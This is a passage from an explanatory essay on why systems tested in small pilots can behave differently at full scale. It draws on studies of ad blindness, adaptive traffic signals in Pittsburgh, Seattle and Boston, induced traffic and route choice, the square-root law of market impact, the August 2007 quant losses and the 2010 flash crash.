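The experiment also shows that people can adapt within minutes if they believe they know how a system works. Users in an ordinary pilot often don't know they are in one, while a full launch may bring news reports and online tutorials. But Cen and colleagues told participants how the algorithm supposedly worked. Users of real platforms have to guess, so the effect of a launch could be weaker or slower.

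### Learning to ignore advertisements

The best field evidence comes from advertising, where companies can measure how people's habits change over months. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a 2015 Google paper by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, studies "ads blindness", in which users become less likely to click on ads, and "ads sightedness", in which they become more likely to.

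A simple comparison can't separate this learning from the direct effect of showing different ads. The researchers therefore showed two groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier.

This method gives no result until the treatment ends, so the researchers added another comparison. Each day, they showed the new ads to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old ones, and compared them with users who had been seeing the new ads all along. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so the difference between them measured learning as it happened.

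The researchers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, fastest at first and then more slowly. The same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well.

A short trial can easily give misleading results when users learn gradually. Suppose a company shows 10 percent more ads, and users eventually become 12 percent less likely to click on each one, with half of that decline occurring in the first 60 days. The company would get 8 percent more total clicks after two weeks, but only about 1.5 percent more after three months. In the long run, it would get 3 percent fewer (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968).

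*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the research paper behind that account, attributes the changes to the quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked. Google used the findings to give ad quality more weight in its auctions. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this benefited both users and the business. They don't give revenue figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit was.

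In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to find out whether members' growing dislike of ads, or blindness to them, could cancel out the early revenue from showing more. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used a nine-year experiment in which Facebook kept a group of users out of its many A/B tests to measure the tests' combined long-term effect. Collis wanted a long period because users can take a while to adjust.

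Even a very long experiment that assigns users at random measures only how users adapt. Hohnhold and colleagues note that it doesn't capture the effect on advertisers or their reactions. An advertiser who loses a few clicks among 1 percent of users has little reason to change a bid, but may well change it when every user sees the new pages. Small tests of trading algorithms have a similar limitation, because other traders may respond to a strategy only once its trades are large enough to notice.

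### When adaptation helps, and when people don't adapt

Adaptation can also make a system work better than it did in the pilot. In Google's experiments, good ads made people more willing to click, so a short trial would have understated the benefit of improving ad quality. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants said they gave extra feedback to help the algorithm find music they liked. If the bank's applicants raised their scores by paying off debts, they might also become more likely to repay, and the bank would want as many applicants as possible to learn the rule.

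Many people never adapt. They may not know how a system works, or may not care enough to change what they do. In the ticket example, if only a third of buyers and sellers responded to the predictions, e would be 0.5 at full deployment instead of 1.5, and the price would settle at £200 instead of rising without limit. A company that assumed everyone would respond could reject a system that would be stable in practice.

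But people who don't adapt can lose out when others do. Once the bank raises its cut-off to 60 to keep out applicants who have inflated their scores, a good applicant with an honest score of 55 has to inflate it too to be approved. If that applicant doesn't know how the score works, the bank will turn them down, although it would have approved them in the pilot.

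## What happened when adaptive traffic signals spread beyond their pilots?

Traffic signals are a useful test of the problems described so far because several cities have extended a new system from a few junctions to whole districts. An adaptive signal changes its timings in response to the traffic it detects, while most American signals run on a timer. The Australian adaptive system SCATS dates from the early 1970s and, according to its brochure, is used at more than 65,000 junctions in over 200 cities.

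### How an adaptive signal works

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed an adaptive system called Surtrac and first tried it in Pittsburgh. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. Cameras count cars as they approach and leave each junction. A small computer in the roadside cabinet groups the cars into clusters, such as those queued at a red light or travelling together, and predicts when each cluster will arrive, up to two minutes ahead. It then looks for the order of letting the clusters through that causes the least total delay to vehicles, and sets the green times to match. It can repeat this calculation every second.

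Suppose the main road has a green light, two cars are waiting on the side road, and a platoon of eight cars is approaching on the main road. Changing the lights takes 5 seconds, and each car takes 2 seconds to pass. If the platoon is 10 seconds away, the signal can serve the side road first. The two cars then wait 5 seconds each, and the eight cars in the platoon wait 4 seconds each for the lights to change back, for a total delay of 2 × 5 + 8 × 4 = 42 seconds. Letting the platoon through first would make the two cars wait 31 seconds each, for a total of 62. But if the platoon is only 5 seconds away, the total delay is 82 seconds if the side road goes first and 52 if the platoon does, so the platoon should go first.

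Suppose ten pedestrians are also waiting to cross when the side road's cars go. If each pedestrian counted as much as a car, the total delay would be 132 seconds if the signal served the side road first and 312 seconds if it held the green for the platoon. A signal that counts only vehicle delay would still let the platoon go first.

Each junction sets the timing of its own lights, but it also sends its immediate neighbours a forecast of the cars it is about to release. The neighbours add these cars to the ones their own cameras have detected. Because each junction's forecast depends partly on the forecasts it has received, information about a group of cars can reach junctions several streets ahead. Surtrac also has a rule that changes the lights early if a queue is likely to back up into the previous junction, and another that stops neighbouring junctions from endlessly revising their schedules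 in response to each other.

Older systems such as SCOOT, which Seattle chose, coordinate junctions centrally. Surtrac has no central computer, so a city can add junctions a few at a time without redesigning the rest. The existing signal controller still enforces minimum and maximum green times, although the Surtrac team raised the maximums.

### Pittsburgh's expansion from 9 junctions to 50

The Surtrac pilot started in June 2012 in East Liberty, a neighbourhood where redevelopment had drastically changed the traffic. Its nine junctions were only 116 metres apart on average. Eight of them already had new cameras and fibre-optic links, so the site was convenient but not necessarily typical of the city.

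To measure the effect, the team drove the 12 busiest routes through the area and recorded each trip with a phone app. They made three weekday runs in each of four periods of the day, plus an extra run in the Friday rush hour, under the old timings in March and again under Surtrac in June. Weighted by traffic volume, travel time fell by 26 percent, waiting time by 41 percent and the number of stops by 31 percent. Estimated emissions fell by 21 percent.

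Some drivers lost time. At midday, 11 of the 12 routes improved, but only eight did in each of the other three periods. No route got worse in all four periods. According to the US Department of Transportation summary *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements of greater than 25*, the old rush-hour timings had generally favoured the routes that got worse.

Three runs per period is a small sample, and the developers were evaluating their own system. They also had no comparison group, so anything else that changed between March and June would look like an effect of Surtrac. But traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, which should have made the results look worse. The rush-hour timings that Surtrac replaced were only about a year old, so the baseline for those hours was not badly outdated. At midday, however, the old signals ran without coordination, and travel time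 fell most then, by 33 percent.

The team added nine more junctions around Bakery Square in November 2013, and *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reports nearly the same improvement there as in the pilot. Slides from Rapid Flow Technologies, the company that Surtrac's creators founded to sell it, report that the expansion cut travel time by 24 percent and waiting time by 42 percent. The similar result is good evidence that the pilot's gain wasn't a fluke of one site. But it doesn't show much about full deployment, because the two sites together had only 18 of the city's 610 signalled junctions, about 3 percent.

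A separate research team later evaluated Surtrac at 23 junctions along Baum Boulevard and Centre Avenue. They compared drives with the system on and off, and used six months of data from the traffic-analytics company INRIX to measure how much travel times varied. Cars stopped significantly less often, and travel times became more predictable. Westbound traffic on both streets moved faster in the morning and evening rush hours, and eastbound traffic on Baum moved faster at midday. But midday speeds fell significantly on Centre Avenue, even though midday had been the pilot's best period.

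Comparing traffic with the system on and off is better than comparing March with June because it reduces the influence of seasons and redevelopment. But drivers who changed their routes after Surtrac arrived won't necessarily change back as soon as engineers turn it off. A short test therefore measures how well the signals handle the traffic already on those streets, and can miss the effect of drivers moving to or from other streets.

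The mixed results don't prove that Surtrac's benefit shrank as the network grew, because the corridor's layout and the baseline both differed from the pilot's, and the researchers did not retest the original nine junctions.

Pittsburgh did not come close to deploying Surtrac citywide in the system's first decade. Bauder's *Pittsburgh expanding system of 'smart' traffic lights to ease congestion* (2018) reported a plan to add more than 150 smart signals within two years. Simek's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* (April 2022) counted 50 Surtrac junctions in Pittsburgh, about 8 percent of the city's signals, although 22 cities were using the system by then. Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (May 2022) still described the expansion as a plan.

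That October, *City of Pittsburgh* (Thompson-Graves, 2022), a status report by an engineer on the project, listed the adaptive system among the items the city had yet to buy. The first phase was still in design. The same month, the chief executive of Miovision, a traffic-technology company, announced in *Welcome, Rapid Flow* (McBride, 2022) that the company had bought Rapid Flow. *CMU Surtrac Signal System* (Iteris, undated), a regional listing, marks the university's agreement to run Surtrac on Pittsburgh's signals as "existing".

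Mobility Lab reports that pedestrians in Pittsburgh complained early on of being stranded at signals optimized for cars. Nick Ross, the city's chief traffic engineer and a cycling advocate, told Simek that the initial system was "very good at moving cars" but had flaws common to adaptive systems. The pilot's results covered only vehicles, so longer waits for pedestrians would not have reduced the reported gain.

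Carnegie Mellon University later upgraded all 50 junctions at the city's request. Its *Surtrac 2.0* (2020) reports an expected increase of 20 to 70 percent in the share of time that pedestrians have a walk signal. At most junctions, the team first ran the new version in "shadow mode", in which the software calculates timings but doesn't control the lights. Engineers can find many faults this way, but they can't see how traffic would respond to the new timings.

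### Seattle's Mercer Street

In April 2017, the Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) introduced SCOOT at 32 junctions on and around Mercer Street, the city's busiest corridor, which leads to the I-5 motorway. SCOOT adjusts the length of each signal cycle, how it divides green time between roads, and the lag between green lights at neighbouring junctions. SDOT's *City of Seattle introduces Mercer Adaptive Signal System To Keep Traffic Moving* (2017) describes equipment that detects vehicles in every lane and software that minimizes overall delay.

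The city compared about a month of data with historical averages for the three-hour morning and evening peaks. In the evening, eastbound drivers saved an average of 2.7 minutes and their travel times became 38 percent more reliable, according to Roads & Bridges' *Seattle deploys adaptive traffic-control system along congested corridor*. Seattle Transit Blog's *Mercer Corridor Project Shows There Are No Silver Bullets* (2017) used the city's figures to estimate that a one-mile trip fell from 12 minutes to 9.3. In the morning, eastbound drivers saved only 18 seconds. Westbound travel times got slightly worse.

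These figures leave out traffic crossing Mercer. Seattle Transit Blog pointed out that all the area's bus routes ran north to south, across Mercer, so giving Mercer more green time could slow thousands of bus passengers, but it had no measurements of this effect. Some buses might have become faster if the quicker traffic on Mercer also stopped queues from blocking the junctions.

Pedestrians started complaining within weeks. In *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb*, Ostrow (2017) described waits of more than three minutes to cross, and walk signals that ended early or did not appear for two or more cycles. Some people gave up and others crossed against the light. The city's evaluation had not measured pedestrians' delays.

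In *Adapting to Mercer Street*, SDOT explained that the system could detect a waiting pedestrian only if somebody pushed the button, and that the city had shortened the walk signal to improve traffic flow. SDOT said that pedestrians who pushed the button still got the minimum time needed to cross Mercer and now had more opportunities to do so.

Two months after the launch, engineers lengthened the walk signal at six junctions, from 7 seconds to 15 at three of them and 40 at the other three. SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer* reports no harm to travel times along Mercer over two weeks. The longer signals were for people crossing the side streets, who walk while Mercer's traffic has a green light. Cars were getting that green anyway, so the shorter walk signal had done little for drivers.

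People crossing Mercer itself do compete with its traffic for signal time. Engineers shortened the signal cycle by 12 seconds throughout Uptown, a neighbourhood at the western end of the corridor, so that everyone there would wait less. Ostrow reports that the city was also willing to stop the signals from skipping walk phases and to measure pedestrian delay in future evaluations. But in 2018, the city's pedestrian advisory board was still objecting that the system didn't count pedestrians.

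In the earlier green-time example, the controller took time from pedestrians because its proxy omitted them. On Mercer, engineers chose the shorter walk signal, while the software had poor information about who was waiting. Neither problem depended on having 32 junctions, and someone timing the signals and waits at a single crossing could have found both. The fault lay in the objective and the measurements, and expansion only exposed more people to it.

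Seattle later adopted a general policy, *SDOT Policy for Traffic Signal Cycle Time, and Pedestrian Signal Timing* (Emery, Chang and Rasmussen, 2021), which required the walk signal to appear in every cycle in the city's main centres and neighbourhood hubs, whether or not anyone presses a button. These areas contain about 65 percent of the city's signalled junctions. The policy also set a normal maximum cycle of 90 seconds downtown. Engineers had to assume a walking speed of 3 feet per second instead of 3.5, which raises the time allowed to cross a 60-foot road from about 17 seconds to 20.

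The policy permits exceptions, such as at places with fewer than 25 pedestrians an hour or where automatic signals would seriously delay buses. Emery and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could increase travel times for all users, including pedestrians, but SDOT expects no noticeable delays in its public summary, *We've updated our traffic signal policy to put the safety of people* (2021).

An automatic walk signal protects pedestrians even if the optimizer's score still omits them, because the optimizer can no longer skip their turn. It also removes the need to detect every waiting person. But cars sometimes stop for an empty crossing.

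Seattle has continued to test adaptive signals. SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025) reports that a pilot at six junctions improved average vehicle travel times by "up to 11 percent", which is the best result, not the typical one. The same project tested cameras that detect pedestrians and cyclists automatically. By then, the city was prioritizing automatic walk signals everywhere. In August 2026, Mayor Katie Wilson issued an executive order on traffic safety. Packer reports in *Wilson Order Tees Up Sweeping Traffic Safety Changes, Accelerating Projects* (2026) that SDOT will explore changing signal timings to improve safety, and calls this a step away from projects meant to increase vehicle speeds.

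### Boston and Google's Green Light

Green Light, a Google Research project, uses Google Maps driving trends to model traffic and recommends changes to existing signal timings, such as moving a few seconds of green from one road to another. City engineers decide whether to make the changes, and Green Light doesn't control signals from second to second. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that Green Light has analysed hundreds of junctions in the city since April 2024, and that engineers have followed its recommendations at 114. The project operates in 18 cities, including Seattle.

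Boston worked with INRIX to evaluate the changes. In the pilot's second phase, average delay fell by 13.5 percent and unnecessary stops by 20 percent at the newly retimed junctions. At the best location, delay fell by 24 percent. The announcement mentions no comparison with similar junctions that kept their old timings.

That omission matters because the programme targets congestion hotspots, where regression to the mean alone would produce some improvement. The city also carried out 81 conventional retimings in the same fiscal year and typically makes more than 1,000 real-time adjustments a month, so some of the improvement may have come from other work nearby. Comparing the 114 junctions with similarly congested ones that had a Green Light recommendation but had not yet been changed would address both problems.

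| Site | Who measured | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Liberty, 9 junctions | Surtrac's developers | Old timings three months earlier | Travel time down 26% |
| Bakery Square expansion | Surtrac's developers | Previous conventional signals | Travel time down 24% |
| Baum and Centre, 23 junctions | A separate research team | Surtrac turned off | Fewer stops; mixed effects on speed |
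| Mercer Street, 32 junctions | The city | Historical averages | Eastbound evening trips 2.7 minutes faster; westbound slightly slower |
| Boston, 114 junctions retimed in all | The city and INRIX | Delay before retiming | Delay down 13.5% at newly retimed junctions |

The 26 percent reduction at 9 junctions and the 13.5 percent reduction at 114 don't isolate the effect of scale, because the first is in travel time and the second is in delay, which excludes time spent moving. If a third of a typical trip is delay, cutting delay by 13.5 percent shortens the trip by only 4.5 percent. The two systems also work differently, and Boston's engineers retimed separate trouble spots instead of putting a whole network under one controller.

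### New traffic

Faster roads can attract people who would otherwise have stayed at home, taken a bus or travelled at another time. Transport researchers call this additional driving induced traffic.

Suppose the average delay at a junction is 0.5 × X/(1 − X) minutes, where X is the share of its capacity in use. This simple formula reflects how steeply delay rises as a junction fills up. Better signal timing raises the junction's capacity from 1,000 cars an hour to 1,125. If 900 cars an hour use it, X falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the delay falls from 4.5 minutes to 2. If the faster trip then attracts another 56 cars an hour, X rises to 0.85 and the delay to 2.8 minutes, which cancels a third of the gain. About 113 extra cars an hour in total would cancel all of it.

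The additional drivers benefit from their trips, so induced traffic has some value. But a city that deployed the system to reduce congestion or emissions would get a smaller reduction than it expected.

A small pilot is unlikely to reveal whether faster trips would lead more people to drive. If a commute passes through 30 signals and three are in the pilot, saving 15 seconds at each shortens the trip by 45 seconds. Few people would start driving for that. The same saving at all 30 signals would be seven and a half minutes, enough for some people to reconsider how they travel.

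Most of the evidence for induced traffic comes from road building. Simek cites a 2011 study by Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner, which found that driving increased whenever an urban area added road capacity. Simek also writes that Surtrac improved traffic flow in East Liberty without the spike in congestion that new lanes would have caused, but gives no traffic counts. According to Ostrow, Seattle was willing to measure travel times on Mercer again to see whether induced demand had erased the early gains.

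### Signals that follow drivers

Even if total traffic stays the same, drivers can change their routes. They move towards the improved junctions, the signals give the extra cars more green time, and that attracts more drivers. Michael Smith, a mathematician at the University of York (not the Smith who led the Surtrac project), published a two-route example of this problem in 1979.

Suppose two roads connect a suburb to a city centre and meet at one signal. The short road has one lane and takes 5 minutes, while the long road has two lanes and takes 7. A road's saturation flow is the number of cars an hour that could pass if its light were always green. Here it is 1,800 for the short road and 3,600 for the long one. Every hour, 1,700 drivers choose whichever road is quicker, including the wait at the signal. The delay formula is the same as before, but X is now the share of each road's available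 green time that its traffic uses.

The old timetable gives the short road 30 percent of the green time. With 450 cars on the short road and 1,250 on the long one, both trips take about 7.5 minutes, so drivers have no reason to switch.

The city then installs a controller that follows a traditional traffic engineering rule and divides the green so that X is the same on both roads. It gives each road a share of the green proportional to the road's traffic divided by its saturation flow, so a road gets more green when more cars use it. Because X is equal, the delay is equal too, so the short road is always 2 minutes quicker.

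| Situation | Cars per hour (short, long) | Green for short road | Trip by short road | Trip by long road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old timetable | 450, 1,250 | 30% | 7.5 min | 7.5 min |
| New controller, before anyone switches | 450, 1,250 | 42% | 5.7 min | 7.7 min |
| Some drivers have switched | 1,000, 700 | 74% | 6.5 min | 8.5 min |
| Most have switched | 1,400, 300 | 90% | 8.1 min | 10.1 min |
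| Everyone has switched | 1,700, 0 | 100% | 13.5 min | Over 15 min |

Before any drivers switch roads, the average wait at the signal falls from 1.02 minutes to 0.74. An evaluation in the first week would correctly report a 28 percent reduction, similar to the results of many real pilots. Months later, every trip takes 13.5 minutes, almost twice as long as under the old timetable. No single driver can save time by returning to the long road, because that trip would take 2 minutes longer.

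The drivers and signals here settle on a bad outcome, whereas retraining a prediction model on data it has influenced may never settle. With 2,400 cars an hour, the drivers and signals would not settle either. Drivers would keep moving to the short road until the signal ran out of capacity, and the queues would then grow for as long as cars kept arriving. If all 2,400 cars used the long road with a permanent green light, each trip would take only 8 minutes.

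Surtrac minimizes delay instead of equalizing X, so these figures aren't a forecast for Pittsburgh. But it also allocates green time according to approaching cars, and its objective has no term for the routes drivers might take next month.

### The P0 rule

Smith proposed a different rule, known as P0. It sets the green times so that saturation flow multiplied by delay is equal on the competing approaches:

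1,800 × delay on the short road = 3,600 × delay on the long road

The delay on the short road must therefore be twice the delay on the long one. If drivers use both roads, the two trips must also take the same time. The short road is 2 minutes faster without delays, so its delay must be 2 minutes longer. The delays are therefore 4 minutes on the short road and 2 minutes on the long one, and every trip takes 9 minutes. With 1,700 cars an hour, 1,475 take the short road and 225 take the long one.

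This arrangement corrects itself. If more drivers move to the short road, the signal has less spare capacity and both delays rise. The short road's delay rises twice as much, so drivers go back to the long road. With 2,400 cars an hour, P0 still keeps every trip at 9 minutes, now with 600 cars on the short road and 1,800 on the long one. In heavier traffic, all drivers move to the long road, so the network can carry almost 3,600 cars an hour.

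Smith proved that, in his model, whenever some combination of routes and green times could carry the traffic, a network under P0 can carry it too. Each signal needs only the saturation flows and delays on its own approaches, so P0 requires no central computer or forecast of drivers' choices.

P0 protects capacity but doesn't minimize travel time. In the example with 1,700 cars, trips under P0 take 9 minutes, which is much better than 13.5 minutes but worse than the 7.5 minutes under the old timetable. A city with plenty of spare capacity might be worse off after adopting P0.

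A simple limit on the flow-following controller would do better here. If it always gave the long road at least 30 percent of the green time, drivers would stop switching to the short road once the queue there cancelled out its advantage, and every trip would take about 7.7 minutes. Real signals have minimum green times that work in a similar way, so few cities are likely to see a collapse as complete as the one in the table.

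### Planning for the drivers' response

Another approach is anticipatory control, in which planners work out how drivers will respond before choosing the timings. Evers and Proost (2015), in *Optimizing Intersections*, analyse this problem for junctions where drivers can choose between routes and find that blocking one route can be the best policy.

In the two-road example, with 1,700 cars an hour, a planner who closed the short road would give the long road a permanent green, and every trip would take 7.45 minutes. No split of the green between the two roads gives a shorter trip. Below about 1,480 cars an hour, the planner should close the long road instead.

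Few cities could close a road with homes and shops on it, and drivers in a real network have many destinations. Anticipatory control also requires an estimate of how many drivers will switch for each minute saved, which a small pilot can't reliably supply.

P0 also has a practical weakness, because Smith's original model treats queues as taking up no road space. P0 uses a 4-minute delay to discourage drivers from taking the short road. At 1,475 cars an hour, that means about 98 cars are waiting at any moment. If each takes up 7 metres, the queue is almost 700 metres long.

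If the short road is only 400 metres long, the queue will extend back to where the two roads divide and block drivers heading for the long one. Later studies that modelled queues as taking up road space found that P0 can then fail to deliver the expected capacity.

The two-route collapse and P0's guarantee are mathematical results that assume drivers know every travel time and always choose the quickest road. Real drivers have habits and incomplete information, although navigation apps bring them closer to that assumption. The evaluations in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Boston measured travel times, delays and stops, but their published results don't include how many drivers changed routes. The Surtrac pilot recorded about 5 percent more traffic in June than in March. The faster lights may have attracted some of those drivers, as may the new department store, but traffic counts from the nine junctions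 alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

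## Why can a trading algorithm profit at small size and lose at large size?

Finance has unusually good data on how a system's actions change the conditions it depends on, because exchanges record every order and the price that follows it. Cities, by contrast, rarely measure how drivers respond to new signals.

A trading algorithm buys when it predicts that a price will rise. To buy many shares, it needs many sellers, and the later ones usually want a higher price than the first. Its own orders therefore push the price up before it has finished buying. This effect, called market impact, can turn a profitable strategy into a losing one even if its predictions stay as accurate as they were in the pilot.

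### The square-root law

Researchers have found that one formula describes average impact in many different markets:

price move = c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Daily volatility is how much the price normally moves in a day, and c is a number that varies between stocks but is usually near 1. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far.

Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, and the law applies to the total. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues report in *The "double" square-root law* (2025) that neither the number of pieces nor the time taken makes much difference to the cost, as long as the order isn't too large a share of trading during that time. An algorithm therefore can't avoid the cost by splitting its order into smaller pieces.

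One explanation for the square root is that few people want to sell close to the current price, and more become willing as it rises. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at 1 cent above the current price, 200 at 2 cents above, and so on. A buyer who takes every offer up to 10 cents above gets 5,500 shares, and one who goes up to 20 cents gets 21,000, nearly four times as many. The number of shares bought grows roughly with the square of the price move, so the price move grows roughly with the square root of the number of shares. Maitrier and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind but say it needs further testing.

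They also shuffled the identities of the traders in their data, which produced artificial large orders that no trader had planned. These had the same impact as real ones. This suggests that an order moves the price whether or not the trader knows anything special about the company.

Earlier estimates of the law mostly came from the records of particular funds or brokers, which may be unusual. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, instead used data on every account that traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between 2012 and 2019. A change to the exchange's systems split the data into two periods, with 942 heavily traded stocks in the first and 1,357 in the second. They estimated the law's exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root and 1 for a straight line, for each stock in each period, giving 2,299 estimates.

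The mean exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When Sato and Kanazawa applied their method to simulated data with a true exponent of exactly 0.5, they got the same mean and almost the same spread, so the shortfall from 0.5 probably comes from the method. The mean of c was 0.842. They left out days when a stock hit the exchange's price limits or emergency halts, so their results cover ordinary trading and give little information about a panic.

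### From profit to loss

Suppose an algorithm trades a stock with a daily volume of $500 million and a normal daily price range of 2 percent, or 200 basis points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percent.) Before market impact, the algorithm gains an average of 20 basis points on each purchase, which traders call its edge. If c is 0.842, an order for 0.01 percent of daily volume moves the price by:

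0.842 × 200 × √0.0001 = 1.7 basis points

The algorithm buys its first shares before the price has moved, so it pays less than the full 1.7 basis points on average. If it buys at a steady rate and the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far, its average cost is two-thirds of the final move, or 1.1 basis points.

| Share of daily volume | Order size | Average cost (basis points) | Profit per order |
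|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $50,000 | 1.1 | $94 |
| 0.1% | $500,000 | 3.6 | $820 |
| 1.4% | $7 million | 13.3 | $4,700 |
| 2.5% | $12.5 million | 17.8 | $2,800 |
| 3.2% | $16 million | 20 | About zero |
| 4% | $20 million | 22.5 | −$4,900 |

A pilot with $50,000 orders would earn almost 19 basis points per order. If the firm expected the same return on $20 million, it would forecast a profit of about $37,800 but lose $4,900.

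Profit peaks when an order is about 1.4 percent of daily volume. Beyond that, each extra share costs more than it earns, because it also raises the price of the shares that follow. A firm that checks only whether its orders make money wouldn't notice this until it passed 3.2 percent, which is the strategy's capacity, the size at which its own costs use up its profit. In this example:

capacity = (edge / (⅔ × c × daily volatility))²

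Capacity is proportional to the square of the edge, so a backtest that overstates the edge by a factor of two, as marketed backtests easily can, overstates capacity by a factor of four. The example ignores the impact of selling the shares later. If selling cost as much as buying, capacity would fall from 3.2 percent of daily volume to 0.8 percent.

A firm can raise its capacity by trading more stocks. If the algorithm's predictions worked equally well for ten similar stocks, the firm could spend $2 million on each. The average cost would be about 7 basis points, and the $20 million would earn about $25,800. But the predictions may be less accurate for the other nine stocks, and a pilot with one stock can't test that.

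### Estimating large costs from small orders

The firm could measure impact during its pilot and use the square-root law to forecast the cost of larger orders, but it would need many orders because the price also moves for other reasons. Suppose these other movements have a standard deviation of 20 basis points during each order. After 100 orders, the average price move would have a standard error of 2 basis points, which is more than the 1.7 basis points of impact the firm is trying to detect. Reducing the error to 0.2 would take about 10,000 orders.

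The law is also less certain for very small orders. Sato and Kanazawa expect impact to grow in proportion to size when orders are small enough. Maitrier and colleagues cite an earlier study that observed this, but in some Tokyo stocks they found that impact stopped shrinking once orders fell below a certain size.

A firm that assumed trading costs per dollar always grow in proportion to trade size would greatly overestimate the cost of large trades. Starting from 1.1 basis points at 0.01 percent of daily volume, it would forecast about 112 basis points at 1 percent, where the square-root law gives 11, and so reject a trade that would have made money.

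The impact of very large orders is also uncertain. Maitrier and colleagues found that impact levelled off after about 50 pieces. This may be because traders place their largest orders when unusually many shares are on offer. If so, a firm that had to trade on an ordinary day would pay more than the data suggest.

The value of c matters as much as the exponent. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) studied Apple shares over 178 trading days using public data, which don't identify traders. Vasaikar estimated an exponent of 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The estimate of c was 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for different traders' orders being mistakenly combined. In the example above, those two values give capacities of about 5 and 19 percent of daily volume, respectively, so a firm that accepts the law could still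 be wrong about its capacity by a factor of four.

### Crowded positions in August 2007

Other firms can use up a strategy's capacity. Suppose ten funds own the same stock, and each wants to sell an amount equal to 1 percent of its daily volume. A fund that sold alone would pay about 11 basis points, as in the earlier example. If all ten sold on the same day and the law applied to their combined orders, the average cost would be about 36 basis points. A fund that had tested its own selling on a quiet day would have no reason to expect the higher cost.

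Something similar probably happened to quantitative hedge funds in August 2007. These funds used computer models to buy some stocks and bet against others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would affect them little. In the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable funds lost heavily, and the press reported that they were down 5 to 30 percent for the month.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its selling moved prices against funds with similar positions. Those funds then sold too, which caused further losses. Funds whose holdings overlapped most with the first seller's lost the most.

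According to Khandani and Lo, the danger had built up as more money went into these strategies. The strategies became less profitable, so funds borrowed more to maintain their returns. Few people realized how crowded the strategies had become. A small fund that tested one of them in early 2007 would have learned its own market impact, but not how much its competitors might have to sell.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) simulated portfolios that followed five well-known rules for picking stocks. One rule favoured companies whose shares were cheap relative to the accounting value of their assets. Between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August, the positions in that portfolio lost about 3 percent of their value. A fund that followed the rule with positions worth eight times its capital would therefore have lost 24 percent of that capital.

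Suppose such a fund started with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions. After the loss, it would have $76 million of capital, which supports only $608 million of positions at the same ratio. It would have to close almost a quarter of its positions at the same time as its competitors. On 10 August, prices recovered nearly all of that week's losses, but funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

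The follow-up also found signs that the selling had started in July, and that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, pulled back from 8 August. With fewer market makers, the same order would have moved prices further than usual.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, and they call their explanation speculative. But the quick recovery supports it, since prices would have been less likely to bounce back if investors had been reacting to lasting bad news about the companies.

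### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes. It recovered most of the loss and closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly concluded that a single large sell order had triggered the crash.

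The order was to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500, to protect an investor's existing shares against a fall. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that each minute, the algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. It ignored price and time, and it finished within 20 minutes.

Tying sales to volume makes sense if high volume means many buyers, but volume also rises when short-term traders quickly resell contracts to one another. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If short-term traders resell those contracts among themselves until volume reaches 20,000, the algorithm increases its sales to 1,800, even though no one has bought them to hold.

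A small trial would almost certainly have missed this. In a market trading 10,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm would have completed a test order for 75 contracts within its first minute, before its own sales could affect the volume it was responding to.

CME, the company that runs the E-Mini market, disputed the regulators' emphasis on this order. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the algorithm was selling. It also said the market was already falling and the order was a legitimate hedge.

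The square-root law partly supports CME's argument. With the Tokyo average for c, an order for 1.3 percent of daily volume should move the price by about a tenth of its normal daily range. The crash was far larger, so the order's size can't explain it under ordinary conditions. The regulators' account depends on the market already being fragile and the algorithm continuing to sell as buyers withdrew. In 2015, US authorities added another possible cause when they charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating E-Mini prices that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

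These explanations can all be partly right. Under any of them, the firm could have run the algorithm on many calm days without learning how it would behave on 6 May.

### Traders that learn to hold back

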